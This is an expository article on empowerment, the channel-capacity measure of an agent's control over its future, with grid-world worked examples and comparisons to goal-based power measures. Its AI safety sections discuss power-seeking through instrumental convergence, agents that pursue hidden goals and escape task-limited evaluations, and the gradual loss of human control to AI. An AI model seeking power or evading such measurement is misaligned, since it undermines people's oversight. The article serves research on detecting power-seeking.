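# Empowerment: measuring an agent's control over its future as the capacity of a channel

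## What empowerment measures

Empowerment is an information-theoretic measure, in bits, of how much an agent's choice of actions could determine what its sensors later register. An agent is anything that acts and senses, such as a bacterium, a person, a robot or a computer program. If nothing it does makes a difference it can perceive, its empowerment is zero. If it can reliably bring about either of two outcomes and tell them apart, it has one bit, and each doubling of the number of outcomes adds another. *Plasticity as the Mirror of Empowerment* (Abel, Bowling and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a car, which has more empowerment with a full tank of fuel than with an empty one because it can reach more outcomes.

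Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv, then at the University of Hertfordshire, introduced empowerment in 2005. Its formula contains no goal and no list of valuable things. This explains much of the later interest in it, including suggestions that one number might stand in for the many resources that make an agent powerful, and that designers of AI systems might try to keep that number low. Whether empowerment is suited to either use depends on exactly what it measures.

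### Actions, world and sensors

The definition starts from a loop that runs in discrete time steps. The agent reads its sensor and picks an action. The action and the current state of the world produce the next state of the world, which produces the next sensor reading. In *All Else Being Equal Be Empowered* (2005), Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv write A for the action, S for the sensor reading and R for the rest of the system, including the environment. If an agent has ten limbs and ten sensors, A can stand for the combined state of all the limbs and S for the combined state of all the sensors.

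Any influence the agent has on its future readings must pass from A through R to S. The 2005 proposal was to treat that path as a communication channel of the kind Claude Shannon analysed mathematically in 1948. The agent at the moment of acting is the sender, the same agent a little later is the receiver, and the world is the channel between them. The more information an agent could pass to its own future readings, the more control it has.

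The original measure counts only control that the agent can perceive, because the message has to arrive at a sensor. In *Empowerment*, the companion paper of the same year, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv describe a neurosurgeon who notices that a person can make a particular neuron in their own brain fire. If the person never perceives the result, even indirectly, this ability adds nothing to their empowerment. Some recent work on AI drops this requirement and measures the agent's effect on the state of the world. Song, Gore and Kleiman-Weiner (2025) do this in *Estimating the Empowerment of Language Model Agents* to capture an agent's true influence. Below, S′ can stand for a later sensor reading or a later state.

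### Entropy, mutual information and capacity

Entropy measures how uncertain a random variable is before anyone observes it:

H(X) = −Σ p(x) log₂ p(x)

A fair coin has an entropy of 1 bit. A coin that lands heads nine times in ten has an entropy of 0.469 bits, because its outcome is easier to predict.

Mutual information measures how far that uncertainty falls, on average, when someone observes a second variable:

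I(X; Y) = H(X) − H(X | Y)

Suppose X is the roll of a fair die and Y is a report of whether the roll was odd or even. Before the report, the roll has six equally likely values, so its entropy is log₂ 6 ≈ 2.58 bits. After the report, three equally likely values remain, and the entropy is log₂ 3 ≈ 1.58 bits. The report therefore carries 1 bit about the roll. Mutual information is symmetric, so the roll also carries 1 bit about the report.

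Channel capacity is the largest mutual information that a channel allows. A channel takes an input X and returns an output Y according to fixed probabilities p(y | x), and the sender is free to choose how often to use each input:

C = max over p(x) of I(X; Y)

Suppose a keypad has three keys, where the first two light a red lamp and the third lights a green one. If a sender presses the three keys equally often, the red lamp lights two times in three, and the lamps carry 0.918 bits of information about the presses. If the sender presses the third key half the time, the two lamps light equally often and carry 1 bit. No other distribution of presses gives more, so the channel's capacity is 1 bit. Capacity therefore depends only on the channel, whereas mutual information also depends on how often the sender presses each key. *Intrinsic motivation as constrained entropy maximization* (2025) describes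 empowerment in the same way, with the link from actions to observations fixed while the distribution over actions varies.

### The definition

Empowerment is the capacity of the channel from actions to later readings. For an agent in state s that takes a single action,

E(s) = max over p(a) of I(A; S′ | s)

where p(a) ranges over every possible way of choosing the action. For n steps, the input is a whole sequence of actions and the output is the reading that follows the last of them:

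Eₙ(s) = max over p(a₁, …, aₙ) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

An agent with five possible actions can choose among 5ⁿ sequences of n actions, where n is called the horizon. The calculation treats each sequence as a single input. In the original version, the agent commits to the whole sequence before it starts, but other versions let it react along the way.

*Informational Principles of Perception-Action Loops and Collective Behaviours* (Capdepuy, 2010) contrasts two ways an agent can have zero empowerment. In a static world, every action leads to the same sensor reading, while in a random world the readings vary independently of the agent's actions. An agent therefore has empowerment only when its readings vary with the actions it chooses.

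The definition requires someone to set the actions, at least in principle, rather than take them from a record of behaviour, because recorded actions can be correlated with outcomes they did not cause. For example, a person might carry an umbrella on dark mornings and leave it at home on bright ones. A diary covering many days would show mutual information between the morning's action and the afternoon's rain because the dark sky accounts for both, even though the umbrella has no effect on the weather.

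*Information Flows in Causal Networks* (Ay and Polani, 2006) describes a small network in which observation alone can suggest a causal influence that does not exist and miss one that does. Two variables, X and Y, each copy a fair random bit W. They always agree, so they share 1 bit of mutual information. But forcing X to a value does not change Y, so the causal flow from X to Y is zero. A fourth variable, Z, is 0 when X and Y agree and 1 when they differ. Without intervention, Z is always 0, so observing it reveals nothing about W. If an experimenter holds Y fixed, however, Z changes whenever W changes, and 1 bit flows from W to Z.

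To isolate the effect of an agent's actions on its later sensor readings, Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2008), in *Keep Your Options Open*, let a random source unconnected with anything else in the system pick the actions. Any correlation between that source and a later reading must then have come through the actions, much as dye found downstream must have come from where hydrologists added it to the river. They compare the procedure to removing the agent's controller and studying its body, the "empty shell" that remains. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013), in *Empowerment*, a survey of the first years of this research, say that observed data are enough, without an experiment, if one can rule out both a common cause of the action and the reading and any influence of the reading on the action.

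### Counting reachable states

Where every action has exactly one result, the formula collapses into something much simpler. Mutual information is symmetric, so one can write I(A; S′) as H(S′) − H(S′ | A). In a deterministic world, anyone who knows the action knows the outcome, which makes H(S′ | A) zero. What remains is H(S′), and the task is to choose actions so that the outcome is as uncertain as possible beforehand. Entropy is highest when all outcomes are equally likely. The agent can always arrange that: it picks one action for each reachable outcome and uses those actions equally often. With N reachable outcomes, each then has probability 1/N, and

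E(s) = log₂ N

In a deterministic world, then, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of distinguishable states the agent can reach.

The standard example is a square grid on which an agent can step north, south, east or west, or stay where it is. The agent's sensor gives its position. If the agent tries to walk into a wall, it does not move.

| Where the agent starts | Steps | Cells it can end on | Empowerment |
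|---|---|---|---|
| Open grid | 1 | 5 | log₂ 5 = 2.32 bits |
| Corner | 1 | 3 | log₂ 3 = 1.58 bits |
| Open grid | 2 | 13 | log₂ 13 = 3.70 bits |
| Corner | 2 | 6 | log₂ 6 = 2.58 bits |

The agent in the corner has the same five actions as the agent in the open, but two of them run into walls and have the same result as staying put. If it chose among the five with equal probability, it would remain in the corner three times in five, and the mutual information would be 1.37 bits. To reach 1.58 bits, it has to treat the three actions that leave it in place as one option, so that it is equally likely to end up in each of the three cells. Over two steps there are 25 action sequences. In the open they lead to only 13 cells, because north-then-east ends on the same cell as east-then-north, and a step out followed by a step back ends where it began.

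Klyubin and colleagues give the number of cells an agent can reach on the open grid in n steps as 2n² + 2n + 1. For five steps, that is 61 cells, or 5.93 bits of empowerment, from 3,125 possible action sequences. The number of action sequences is therefore a poor guide to an agent's empowerment. It sets an upper bound, but on the grid the gap between that bound and the true value grows with every step.

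They also computed empowerment for every cell of a ten-by-ten maze. Over five steps, it ranged from 3.46 bits (11 reachable cells) to 5.52 bits (46 reachable cells). Over ten steps, cells with high empowerment tended to have a short average path to the rest of the maze, even though the formula includes nothing specific to mazes or shortest paths.

### Noise

Most actions do not have a guaranteed result, and counting outcomes gives the wrong answer for them. Imagine a device with a red button, a green button, and a lamp of each color. Pressing a button lights the matching lamp nine times in ten and the other lamp one time in ten. Both lamps are reachable, so a count would still give one bit.

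The full formula gives less. If the user presses the buttons equally often, each lamp lights half the time and H(S′) is 1 bit. Once the button is known, one lamp has a nine in ten chance of lighting and the other has a one in ten chance, so H(S′ | A) is 0.469 bits. The difference is 0.531 bits, and by symmetry no other mix of presses gives more. Capdepuy analyses the same channel with an error rate of one in four, where the capacity drops to about 0.19 bits. At an error rate of one in two, the capacity is zero, as in the random world described above.

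As the error rate rises past 50%, the capacity increases again. A device that always lights the opposite lamp from the one on the button's label has a capacity of one full bit, because a user who knows this can still light either lamp. Empowerment measures how reliably the outcome depends on the action, not whether the outcome matches the label.

A fraction of a bit is harder to interpret for an agent. In communication engineering, a capacity of 0.531 bits means that a sender with a good enough code could get close to 531 bits through per thousand presses with almost no errors. That guarantee applies to long runs of repeated use, and *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) makes this point about its own version of the measure. For an agent that will press the button only once, in a situation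 that will not recur, 0.531 instead rates the situation on a scale where 0 is no control and 1 is a reliable choice between two outcomes. The capacity of a simple symmetric device like this one can be calculated by hand, and an iterative algorithm from 1972 finds the maximum for noisy worlds in general.

### What an agent could do and what it does

The maximising distribution p(a) is what Ruiz-Serra and colleagues call "a device for scoring the state", not a prediction of the agent's behaviour or advice to it. On the open grid, this distribution is an even mix of the five moves, so an agent that followed it would wander at random. An agent that sought empowerment would instead score each position within reach and walk to the best one. Salge and colleagues therefore stress that such an agent calculates how it could affect the world without acting on that potential.

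The capacity is for this reason often called potential empowerment. It has a counterpart, effective empowerment, which is the mutual information between actions and later states that a particular policy (a rule for choosing actions) in fact produces. The formula is the same with the maximisation removed:

effective empowerment of policy π in state s = I(A; S′ | s), with actions drawn from π

For the same actions and horizon, effective empowerment is at most equal to potential empowerment, because potential empowerment is the maximum over a set of policies that includes the agent's own. An agent in the middle of the open grid has a potential empowerment of 2.32 bits over one step. If it always steps east, its effective empowerment is zero, because its action is already certain and its landing position gives no further information about it. If it tossed a coin to choose between east and west,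 its effective empowerment would be 1 bit.

In *The Geometry of Empowerment*, Ji, Levine and colleagues (2026) illustrate the difference between potential and effective empowerment with a mountain that is easier to descend than to climb. An agent that seeks potential empowerment climbs to the peak and stays there, because every trail starts from the peak. Policies that maximise effective empowerment use those options by taking a different trail down each time. Researchers do not always distinguish the two, as Ji and colleagues complain, and a good deal of machine learning work that cites the 2005 definition actually maximises effective empowerment.

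Effective empowerment depends on how an agent behaves, so it may be possible to estimate it from a log of the agent's actions and what followed. Song and colleagues do this for AI agents built on language models, averaging over the states the agent visits and measuring the effect of each action after a random delay. Potential empowerment depends on what would have happened under actions the agent may never have tried, so estimating it requires more than a log, either experiments or a trusted model of the world.

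### Where the idea came from

The three Hertfordshire researchers objected that designers of adaptive systems had to write a new utility function, a rule for scoring situations, for every new task. Living things seemed to manage with something more general. One known mechanism was homeostasis, in which an organism keeps certain variables, such as body temperature, within bounds. But these variables differ from one group of organisms to another, and the choice has to evolve each time. Evolution is also slow, because populations are small compared with the range of possible behaviours and an animal killed by a mistake cannot learn from it.

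In their 2005 papers, Klyubin and colleagues looked for what some familiar measures of doing well have in common. A bacterium that feeds on sugar does better where sugar is plentiful, a chimpanzee with high status has more choice of mates, and a person with money in the bank can take up more activities. Players of the board game Othello improved markedly once they learned to watch their "mobility", the number of moves open to them. In each case it is better to have more options, which Klyubin and colleagues summed up as "everything else being equal, keep your options open." They observed that counting the available actions would not capture this, since different actions may have the same result and a single action may have several possible results. Channel capacity accounts for both possibilities.

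Empowerment is meant to be local and universal, and Salge and colleagues later listed task-independence separately. "Local" means that an agent can calculate it from the dynamics around it, without a map of the whole world or an endless record of the past, and soon enough to act on the result. In practice an agent has only an estimate, which is as good as its model of those dynamics. "Universal" means that the same definition applies to any agent and any world that can be described with probabilities, so changing an agent's body or sensors changes the value but not the formula. "Task-independent" means that no goal or reward enters the calculation. As a result, empowerment doesn't measure how much a choice matters, and a choice between two lamp colours counts as one bit, the same as a choice between feeding and starving.

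The biological hypothesis was that organisms behave as if they sought empowerment when nothing more specific drives them. By 2013, Salge and colleagues had examples from simulations that supported it, but said these were not conclusive. The definition of empowerment doesn't depend on this hypothesis, so one can compute an agent's empowerment even if evolution never favoured seeking it.

### Why AI safety researchers took an interest

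*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), an influential list of research problems, described empowerment as perhaps the best-known measure of an agent's potential for influence over its environment. The paper considered penalising empowerment, since one might want a system to stay out of positions from which it could easily cause side effects, even if it had not yet caused any. It also expressed reservations about how well empowerment tracks real impact.

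Empowerment is attractive because it measures an agent's power without anyone having to know its goals. Developers cannot directly observe what an AI system is trying to achieve, and a test built around particular tasks shows only how well the system does on those tasks. Song and colleagues argue that evaluations limited to a few end goals may fail to detect an agent that pursues a different one. In theory, optimal agents tend to acquire power across a wide range of objectives, a pattern known as instrumental convergence, so growing power could be a warning sign even when nobody knows what it is for.

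Ruiz-Serra and colleagues add a second use, which is to track how much control people lose as AI systems take over more decisions. People may lose it through many small transfers, each unremarkable by itself, so tracking the loss also requires a number. A measure that doesn't depend on goals might therefore apply both to a machine whose aims are hidden and to a person whose aims the machine usually doesn't know and shouldn't guess.

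## Why money, tools and access all register as empowerment

A measure without a specified goal can replace a list of resources only if very different resources raise it in the same way. Klyubin and colleagues give the examples of money, social status and sugar, which have no exchange rate between them but each increase what their owner could go on to do. Sugar helps a bacterium live longer, so it can reach more of the places where it might reproduce.

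Salge and colleagues note that most people would rather own a corkscrew than not, even with no bottle to open, and can decide this without comparing whole lives with and without one. People would also rather be rich than poor, healthy than sick, and free than in prison. Salge, Glackin and Polani (2014), in *Changing the Environment Based on Empowerment as Intrinsic Motivation*, add leading a gang to the drives that empowerment is meant to unify.

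Money, tools and access all add outcomes that the agent can bring about and tell apart. Suppose a person at home could bring about eight different evenings, and a corkscrew lets each of them end with a bottle either open or shut. The person now has sixteen possible outcomes, so empowerment rises by one bit, from log₂ 8 = 3 to log₂ 16 = 4. A bus ticket or a helpful neighbour that doubled the number of outcomes would also add one bit. The corkscrew adds nothing if there is no bottle in the house and no time to buy one before the horizon.

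Klyubin and colleagues used the same formula to calculate an agent's empowerment near a box it can push, which acts as a simple tool, and near one it cannot. On the open grid, the agent can end on any of 61 cells after five steps, which gives 5.93 bits. If it can push the box, and its sensor gives the box's position as well as the agent's, its empowerment near the box rises to as much as 7.79 bits, or about 221 combinations of positions. The agent can still reach only the same 61 cells, but different routes to the same cell can now leave the box in different places. A box that the agent cannot push is only an obstacle, and empowerment close to it falls slightly, to as little as 5.86 bits.

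### What a budget buys

Unlike a box, money runs out. Tsiokos (2026), in *To Throw a Stone with Six Birds*, a paper on what makes a simple simulated system an agent, builds this limit into the definition. Each action a has a cost c(a), and the agent starts in state s with a budget r(s). A sequence of actions counts only if the agent can afford all of it:

c(a₁) + … + c(aₙ) ≤ r(s)

Feasible empowerment is the channel capacity with only the affordable sequences as inputs:

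E_feas(s) = max over p(affordable sequences) of I(A₁, …, Aₙ; Sₙ | s)

Suppose each move on the open grid costs one coin and staying put is free. The agent has five time steps, and its sensor gives its position but not its balance.

| Coins | Cells it can end on | Feasible empowerment | Gain from the last coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 bits | – |
| 1 | 5 | 2.32 bits | 2.32 |
| 2 | 13 | 3.70 bits | 1.38 |
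| 3 | 25 | 4.64 bits | 0.94 |
| 4 | 41 | 5.36 bits | 0.71 |
| 5 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 0.57 |
| 6 | 61 | 5.93 bits | 0 |

Each coin up to the fifth lets the agent reach more new cells than the one before, but adds fewer bits, because a logarithm depends on proportional growth. The sixth coin adds nothing because the agent has no time to spend it, though it would be useful with a longer horizon.

More money can never lower feasible empowerment in this example, because the agent can leave the additional sequences unused. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) proves a matching result about an agent's success at a fixed objective. If the old options keep their values and remain available at no extra cost, adding options cannot reduce the best expected value the agent can attain. The gain may be zero, and the proof does not cover whether the agent uses its new options well. Many real resources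 also fail to meet these conditions. A loan, for example, adds money now, but the repayments take away later options.

Tsiokos checks only whether an agent can afford a plan from its starting balance, so the test excludes a plan to earn ten coins on the first step and spend them on the second. Tsiokos accepts this as a simplification and notes that the error can go in either direction.

The same paper includes a simulation in which an agent moves around a ring, suffers random damage and pays for repairs. Across 64 combinations of damage rate and repair price, median feasible empowerment over two steps ranged from zero to 2.32 bits, which is equivalent to choosing reliably among five outcomes. It reached zero where damage was frequent and repairs were expensive, partly because Tsiokos defines it as zero whenever the agent has no state from which it can guarantee staying solvent and undamaged.

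Some resources make existing actions more reliable instead of adding new ones. In another version of the ring, all actions were free and the agent had one of three skill levels, slipping less often at each higher level. Median empowerment rose with skill, from 0.73 to 1.00 to 1.34 bits. Practice, better tools and better information could all have this effect, which a count of reachable outcomes would not show.

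A robot with continuous controls is often limited by power rather than by a price per action. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) uses water-filling, a standard method that divides a fixed amount of power among the independent directions in which an agent can push a system, favouring those where a given push has the largest effect relative to the noise. If there is only one direction, with signal power P and noise power N, the capacity is ½ log₂(1 + P/N). Raising P from 3N to 15N to 63N raises the capacity from 1 to 2 to 3 bits. More power always increases the capacity, but each further bit takes four times as much additional power as the one before. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) turns this relation into a measure of efficiency, empowerment per joule.

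### The maze and the key

A good location is a resource too. In Klyubin and colleagues' ten-by-ten maze, the agent has the same actions and the same sensor in every cell, so any difference in empowerment comes from where it stands. Over one step, empowerment ranges from 1 to 2.32 bits and depends only on the walls next to the agent. Over ten steps, it ranges from 4.50 to 6.41 bits, and from the best cell the agent can reach 85 of the maze's 100 cells.

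In this maze, cells with high empowerment have short average paths to other cells, but this need not hold elsewhere. Klyubin and colleagues point out that the relationship would fail if the maze contained a predator. A dead agent has zero empowerment because all its actions have the same effect. Cells near the predator would therefore lose empowerment, while their distances to other cells stayed the same. In their 2013 survey, Salge and colleagues cited further simulations in which empowerment correlated with centrality, but wrote that nobody had worked out in general when it would.

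In 2026, Ji and colleagues tested an agent on a five-by-five grid, parts of which it could enter only with a key. The agent started at the bottom of a hallway, and the key lay at the top. At each step the agent received a reward equal to the potential empowerment of its current state, with no bonus for the key. After training, it walked to the key, picked it up and went to the centre square.

The centre square lies on the straight route from the start to the key, so the agent could have taken a central position without fetching the key. Fetching it was worthwhile because an agent that holds the key can reach more of the grid from the centre. Ji and colleagues did not have to tell the agent that keys are valuable, because empowerment does not require a list of resources. It still requires knowledge of what each thing does, so they had to supply a model of the world in which holding the key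 is part of the state and changes where the agent can go.

### The radius of the reachable futures

Ji and colleagues also proved a theorem about the sense in which the agent's preferred states are central. Their version of empowerment differs slightly from the 2005 one. The agent commits to a skill, a rule for acting that can respond to events along the way, rather than to a fixed sequence of actions. After each step the run continues with probability γ, so it ends at a random time. With γ at 0.95, a run lasts around 20 steps on average.

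Each skill produces a probability distribution p over the states where the run might end. Let 𝒫(s) be the set of all the distributions that the agent could produce from state s. The theorem is

E(s) = min over q of max over p in 𝒫(s) of D(p ‖ q)

where D is the KL divergence, a measure in bits of how far one distribution lies from another:

D(p ‖ q) = Σ p(x) log₂ (p(x) / q(x))

It is zero when p and q are the same, and it grows when p gives high probability to outcomes that q makes unlikely.

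In the formula, q can be read as an observer's forecast of where the agent will end up, made without knowing which skill the agent has chosen. The observer chooses q to minimize the mismatch with the skill whose results fit the forecast worst. The mismatch that remains is the agent's potential empowerment. Geometrically, q is the centre of the smallest ball that contains every reachable future, and empowerment is the ball's radius.

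If an agent can reliably reach any of four states, the observer's best forecast gives each a probability of one quarter. Every certain outcome is then log₂ 4 = 2 bits from the forecast. Any other forecast would give some state less than a quarter and put it more than 2 bits away. The formula also works with noise. For the device whose buttons light the matching lamp nine times in ten, the best forecast is even odds, and the distribution (0.9, 0.1) is 0.531 bits from it, which matches the capacity under the original definition.

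The two calculations agree because mutual information is the average divergence between the results of each skill and the results of all the skills mixed together. If one skill's results lay further from the mixture than the rest, the agent could increase the information by choosing that skill more often, which would pull the mixture towards those results. At the maximum, the results of every skill in use are equally far from the mixture at the centre. This is a standard property of communication channels, which Ji and colleagues apply to the states an agent could occupy.

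By the theorem, a resource that adds futures without removing any cannot reduce empowerment, because it enlarges 𝒫(s) and a larger set cannot have a smaller radius. The radius grows exactly when at least one of the new futures lies outside the old ball. For example, if the lamp device gains a third button that lights one of the two lamps at random, empowerment stays at 0.531 bits, because the button produces the even odds that were already the centre of the ball. A button that lights a third lamp would raise empowerment.

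This is the strongest support for using one quantity to represent many resources. Nobody has to decide in advance that money, keys or allies matter, because anything that widens the range of futures an agent can reach counts automatically. Access to an account should count for the same reason, and Song and colleagues examined logins by agents built on language models.

### Why doorways score high

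Ji and colleagues give a second formula for the same quantity, in terms of time saved. Suppose an agent restarts from the same state until a run ends at a particular target. It could pick a new skill at random for each attempt or stick to one skill that suits the target. Potential empowerment is the average saving from sticking to one skill, where each halving of the expected number of attempts counts as one bit. With four reliable outcomes, a random choice needs four attempts on average and the right skill needs one. That is two halvings, so the agent has two bits.

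When the agent is in a doorway between two rooms, its first decision determines which room it ends up in. An agent that chose at random would enter the wrong room on about half of its attempts, so committing to one room helps a lot. When the agent starts deep inside a room, many runs end before it gets out, whichever skill it picks. Its choice still affects where in the room it stops, but has less influence over which room it ends up in.

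Ji and colleagues computed this for eight-by-eight grids. Without walls, the centre had the highest empowerment. When they added a wall with a narrow opening, the high values moved to the opening, even when it was near a corner. With γ at 0.5, where the horizon is very short, the middle of each room also scored high, whereas at 0.95 the high values followed the opening.

The formula holds for every state, so it explains how a doorway can score high but doesn't prove that every doorway must. It also concerns only where the agent can go. A person who controls a doorway may have power because they can keep others out, but these one-agent grids don't measure that power.

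### From more options to more reward

None of this shows that empowerment helps an agent achieve anything, but Salge and colleagues proposed that it does. Their AI Empowerment Hypothesis is that seeking empowerment, with no task in view, produces behaviour useful for a range of tasks. They named one clear exception, which is that an agent that only seeks empowerment will not go to a goal state with low empowerment. Their evidence was a collection of worked examples, such as balancing a pole and finding central places in a maze.

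Ji and colleagues describe their own result as a partial answer. They consider an agent that has already learned a set of skills, then finds out what is rewarding and picks the best skill for it. Let J(s) be the reward that the agent can expect on average over many possible reward functions, and let I be the mutual information between its choice of skill and the state where it ends up. Then

J(s) ≥ I / (c√(2π)), with c ≈ 0.8

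The divisor comes to about 2. The bound applies to any set of skills, and for the best possible set I is the potential empowerment of the state. Here I is in natural-log units, and one bit is 0.69 of those, so each bit guarantees an average reward of about 0.34. The result depends on several assumptions:

- The world has a finite number of states.
- The reward of each state is an independent random draw from a normal distribution with mean zero. In the simplest case every state has the same variance, equal to the number of states, so no state is more likely than another to be valuable. An agent with only one skill would then average zero, which makes J the benefit of having a choice.
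- The agent's score is the expected reward of the state where the run ends. It gets nothing extra for variety or for avoiding risk.
- The agent learns the rewards before it chooses and correctly identifies its best skill, at no cost.
- It can only choose among the skills it already has, and it cannot adjust them to the new reward.

In the proof, a lot of information guarantees some reward because the information can be large only if the skills lead to very different distributions over states. When the distributions differ that much, a random reward function will usually make some of the skills clearly better than average.

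The bound is often far below what the agent would get. With two reliable outcomes, the agent has one bit and the bound is 0.34, but the better of the two random rewards averages 0.80. With sixteen outcomes, the agent has four bits and the bound is 1.37, but the best reward averages 7.06. Ji and colleagues saw the same pattern in their own small worlds, where the bound became looser as they added outcomes and tighter as they made the agent's control more reliable. The bound is most informative for an agent with reliable control over a few outcomes.

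Under these assumptions, a resource that only adds options cannot lower an agent's potential empowerment, so it cannot lower the reward that the agent's best set of skills guarantees. But a higher guarantee does not always mean a higher reward, and Ji and colleagues also construct cases in which the state with more empowerment is the worse place to pursue a goal.

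## Where control in bits differs from the power to reach goals

Empowerment depends on how many futures an agent can bring about and tell apart, regardless of their value. The lower bound on reward in the previous section applies to an agent for which every state is equally likely to be valuable, but most people and machines pursue particular goals. Two other measures of power start from goals, and comparing them with empowerment shows when empowerment is a good guide to what an agent can achieve.

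### Two measures that start from goals

Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. They represent a goal by a reward function R, which assigns a number to every state, and they choose a probability distribution D over reward functions. For each R, the optimal value V*(s) is the largest total reward the agent can expect from state s, where a reward t steps away counts for γᵗ of its size. Their measure, written POWER in capitals, averages this value over D with two adjustments:

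POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × average over R of [V*(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) leaves out the reward for the agent's current state, which it cannot change. The factor in front converts a total over many steps into a reward per step, so the result stays finite as γ approaches 1.

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, measure a person's power by the goals they could attain. A goal is a set of states, such as all the states in which a door is open. For each goal g on a list, C(s, g) is the probability that the person would attain g from state s if they tried, with a discount for delay. Individual power is

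I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

where the sum runs over all the goals on the list. Heitzig and Potham derive this form from a set of axioms. Adding an unreachable goal must make no difference. Discounting every goal equally must not change which of two states ranks higher, and this leads to a power function. A choice between two certain outcomes must count for more than a choice between two coin tosses, which requires ζ to be greater than 1. If two situations have no effect on each other, the person's power in them must add up, which requires a logarithm. Heitzig and Potham suggest ζ = 2, while Ruiz-Serra and colleagues also allow ζ = 1, where the sum is just the total of the attainment probabilities.

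POWER assumes that the agent acts optimally for each reward function. Individual power instead uses a model of how the person behaves, including their mistakes.

### Three measures of the same choice

Suppose an agent makes a single choice among k outcomes and can bring about any of them with certainty. For individual power, let each outcome be a goal. For POWER, let each outcome's reward be an independent random number between 0 and 1. Empowerment and individual power are then both log₂ k, while POWER is the average value of the largest of the k rewards, k/(k + 1).

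| Certain outcomes | Empowerment | Individual power | POWER |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0.50 |
| 2 | 1 bit | 1 bit | 0.67 |
| 4 | 2 bits | 2 bits | 0.80 |
| 8 | 3 bits | 3 bits | 0.89 |
| 16 | 4 bits | 4 bits | 0.94 |

The three measures rank these situations in the same order. POWER levels off because the best of eight random numbers is already close to the maximum. Doubling the outcomes from 8 to 16 therefore adds one bit of empowerment but only 0.05 of POWER.

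Noise reduces empowerment more than it reduces the other two measures. When the two buttons of the lamp device work nine times in ten, empowerment falls from 1 bit to 0.531. Individual power falls to 0.85 bits with ζ = 1, or 0.70 with ζ = 2. POWER falls only from 0.667 to 0.633. Since an agent with no choice has a POWER of 0.5, the unreliable buttons still provide four-fifths of the benefit of reliable ones. Expected reward changes in proportion to the probabilities, whereas information drops steeply when outcomes become even slightly ambiguous.

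A person's own mistakes don't affect their empowerment, because the capacity is a maximum over all ways of acting. Heitzig and Potham prove that, for a single choice in which the outcomes are the goals and ζ = 1, the individual power of a perfectly rational person is at least as high as their empowerment. For someone who makes mistakes, it can be lower. For example, a person might be eleven times as likely to choose the option they want as any particular other option. With ζ = 2, their individual power is zero when they have one option and 1.60 bits when they have ten. With a hundred options, they choose the one they want only one time in ten, and their individual power is zero again, although their empowerment has risen to 6.64 bits.

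POWER has a similar problem. Turner and colleagues note that some policy would have the reader pick a winning lottery ticket, yet it seems wrong to say the reader has the power to win. They therefore also define a version of POWER that replaces the optimal policy with the one the agent would actually come up with.

### The toggle board

In November 2026, Ruiz-Serra and colleagues described a case in which empowerment is highest when the person can achieve nothing they want. A person stands in a hub with doors to four rooms and wants to enter one of them. The hub also has seven switches, which affect nothing else and which the person doesn't care about. A robot either lets the doors open and freezes the switches, or lets the switches work and keeps the doors shut. The person has three steps in which to act.

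Ruiz-Serra and colleagues count whole trajectories instead of final states, and they let the person react to events along the way. If the switches work, at each of the three steps the person can flip one of seven switches or wait. This gives 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 trajectories, or 9 bits. If the doors work, the person can enter any of the four rooms at the first, second or third step, or never enter one, which gives 13 trajectories, or 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore 5.3 bits higher when the person cannot enter any room.

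The original definition, which considers only the final state, gives the same ranking. After three steps the switches can be in any of 64 settings, which is 6 bits, while the doors allow only five final positions, or 2.32 bits. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues prove that under their trajectory-based version the board always scores higher if it has more switches than there are rooms, and that adding switches or steps widens the gap without limit.

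The board is artificial, but ordinary environments are also full of details that nobody cares about. As Ruiz-Serra and colleagues put it, people care whether a room is clean, not where each dust particle lies. A robot that could place every particle would have an enormous number of bits of empowerment.

Individual power correctly ranks the working doors above the working switches. With working doors, the person can attain all four goals and has 2 bits. With working switches, the probability of attaining each goal is zero, so the logarithm is minus infinity. POWER gives the same ranking if only the rooms carry rewards. But suppose that every combination of position and switch settings has its own random reward between 0 and 1. A patient agent with unlimited time could then reach 128 switch settings, for a POWER of 0.99, whereas the doors would give it five positions and a POWER of 0.83. Both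 measures rank the doors first only if someone specifies that the rooms matter and the switches don't.

### From attaining goals to influencing the world

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues connect individual power to empowerment through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the person's goal G and the trajectory ξ that follows, or how much an observer could learn about the goal by watching. They prove a chain of inequalities:

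B(s) ≤ I(G; ξ | s) ≤ I(A → ξ | s) ≤ E(s)

B is a lower bound calculated from individual power, and I(G; ξ | s) is goal revelation. I(A → ξ | s) is directed information, a version of mutual information that counts only the influence of actions on later states. E is empowerment, defined as the largest directed information that any way of behaving could produce.

Directed information is necessary because people respond to what they see. If a person sees a coin land and calls out the side that came up, the call and the coin share 1 bit of ordinary mutual information, but the directed information from the call to the coin is zero because the person had no influence on the coin.

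Empowerment is a maximum over all ways of behaving, so the directed information from the person's actual behaviour cannot exceed it. Goal revelation cannot exceed directed information, because the person's goal affects the world only through their actions. Any gap between goal revelation and directed information comes from behaviour that the goal does not explain, such as experimentation or random choice. There is no gap if the person follows a fixed rule for each goal.

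To derive the floor, imagine an observer who guesses that the person wanted whichever goal they attained. If people usually attain the goals they pursue, this guess is usually right, so the trajectory must contain information about the goal. Fano's inequality, a standard result in information theory, makes this precise. For N equally likely goals,

B = log₂ N − h(e) − e log₂(N − 1), with e = 1 − 2^I / N

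where h(e) is the entropy of an event with probability e. With ζ = 1 and no discount for delay, e is the average probability of failure. If e is worse than the error rate of a random guess, B is zero. The formula requires that no trajectory can satisfy two goals at once.

For a person who always heads straight for the room they want, the toggle board gives these values:

| | Floor B | Goal revelation | Directed information | Empowerment |
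|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doors work | 2 bits | 2 bits | 2 bits | 3.70 bits |
| Switches work | 0 bits | 0 bits | 0 bits | 9 bits |

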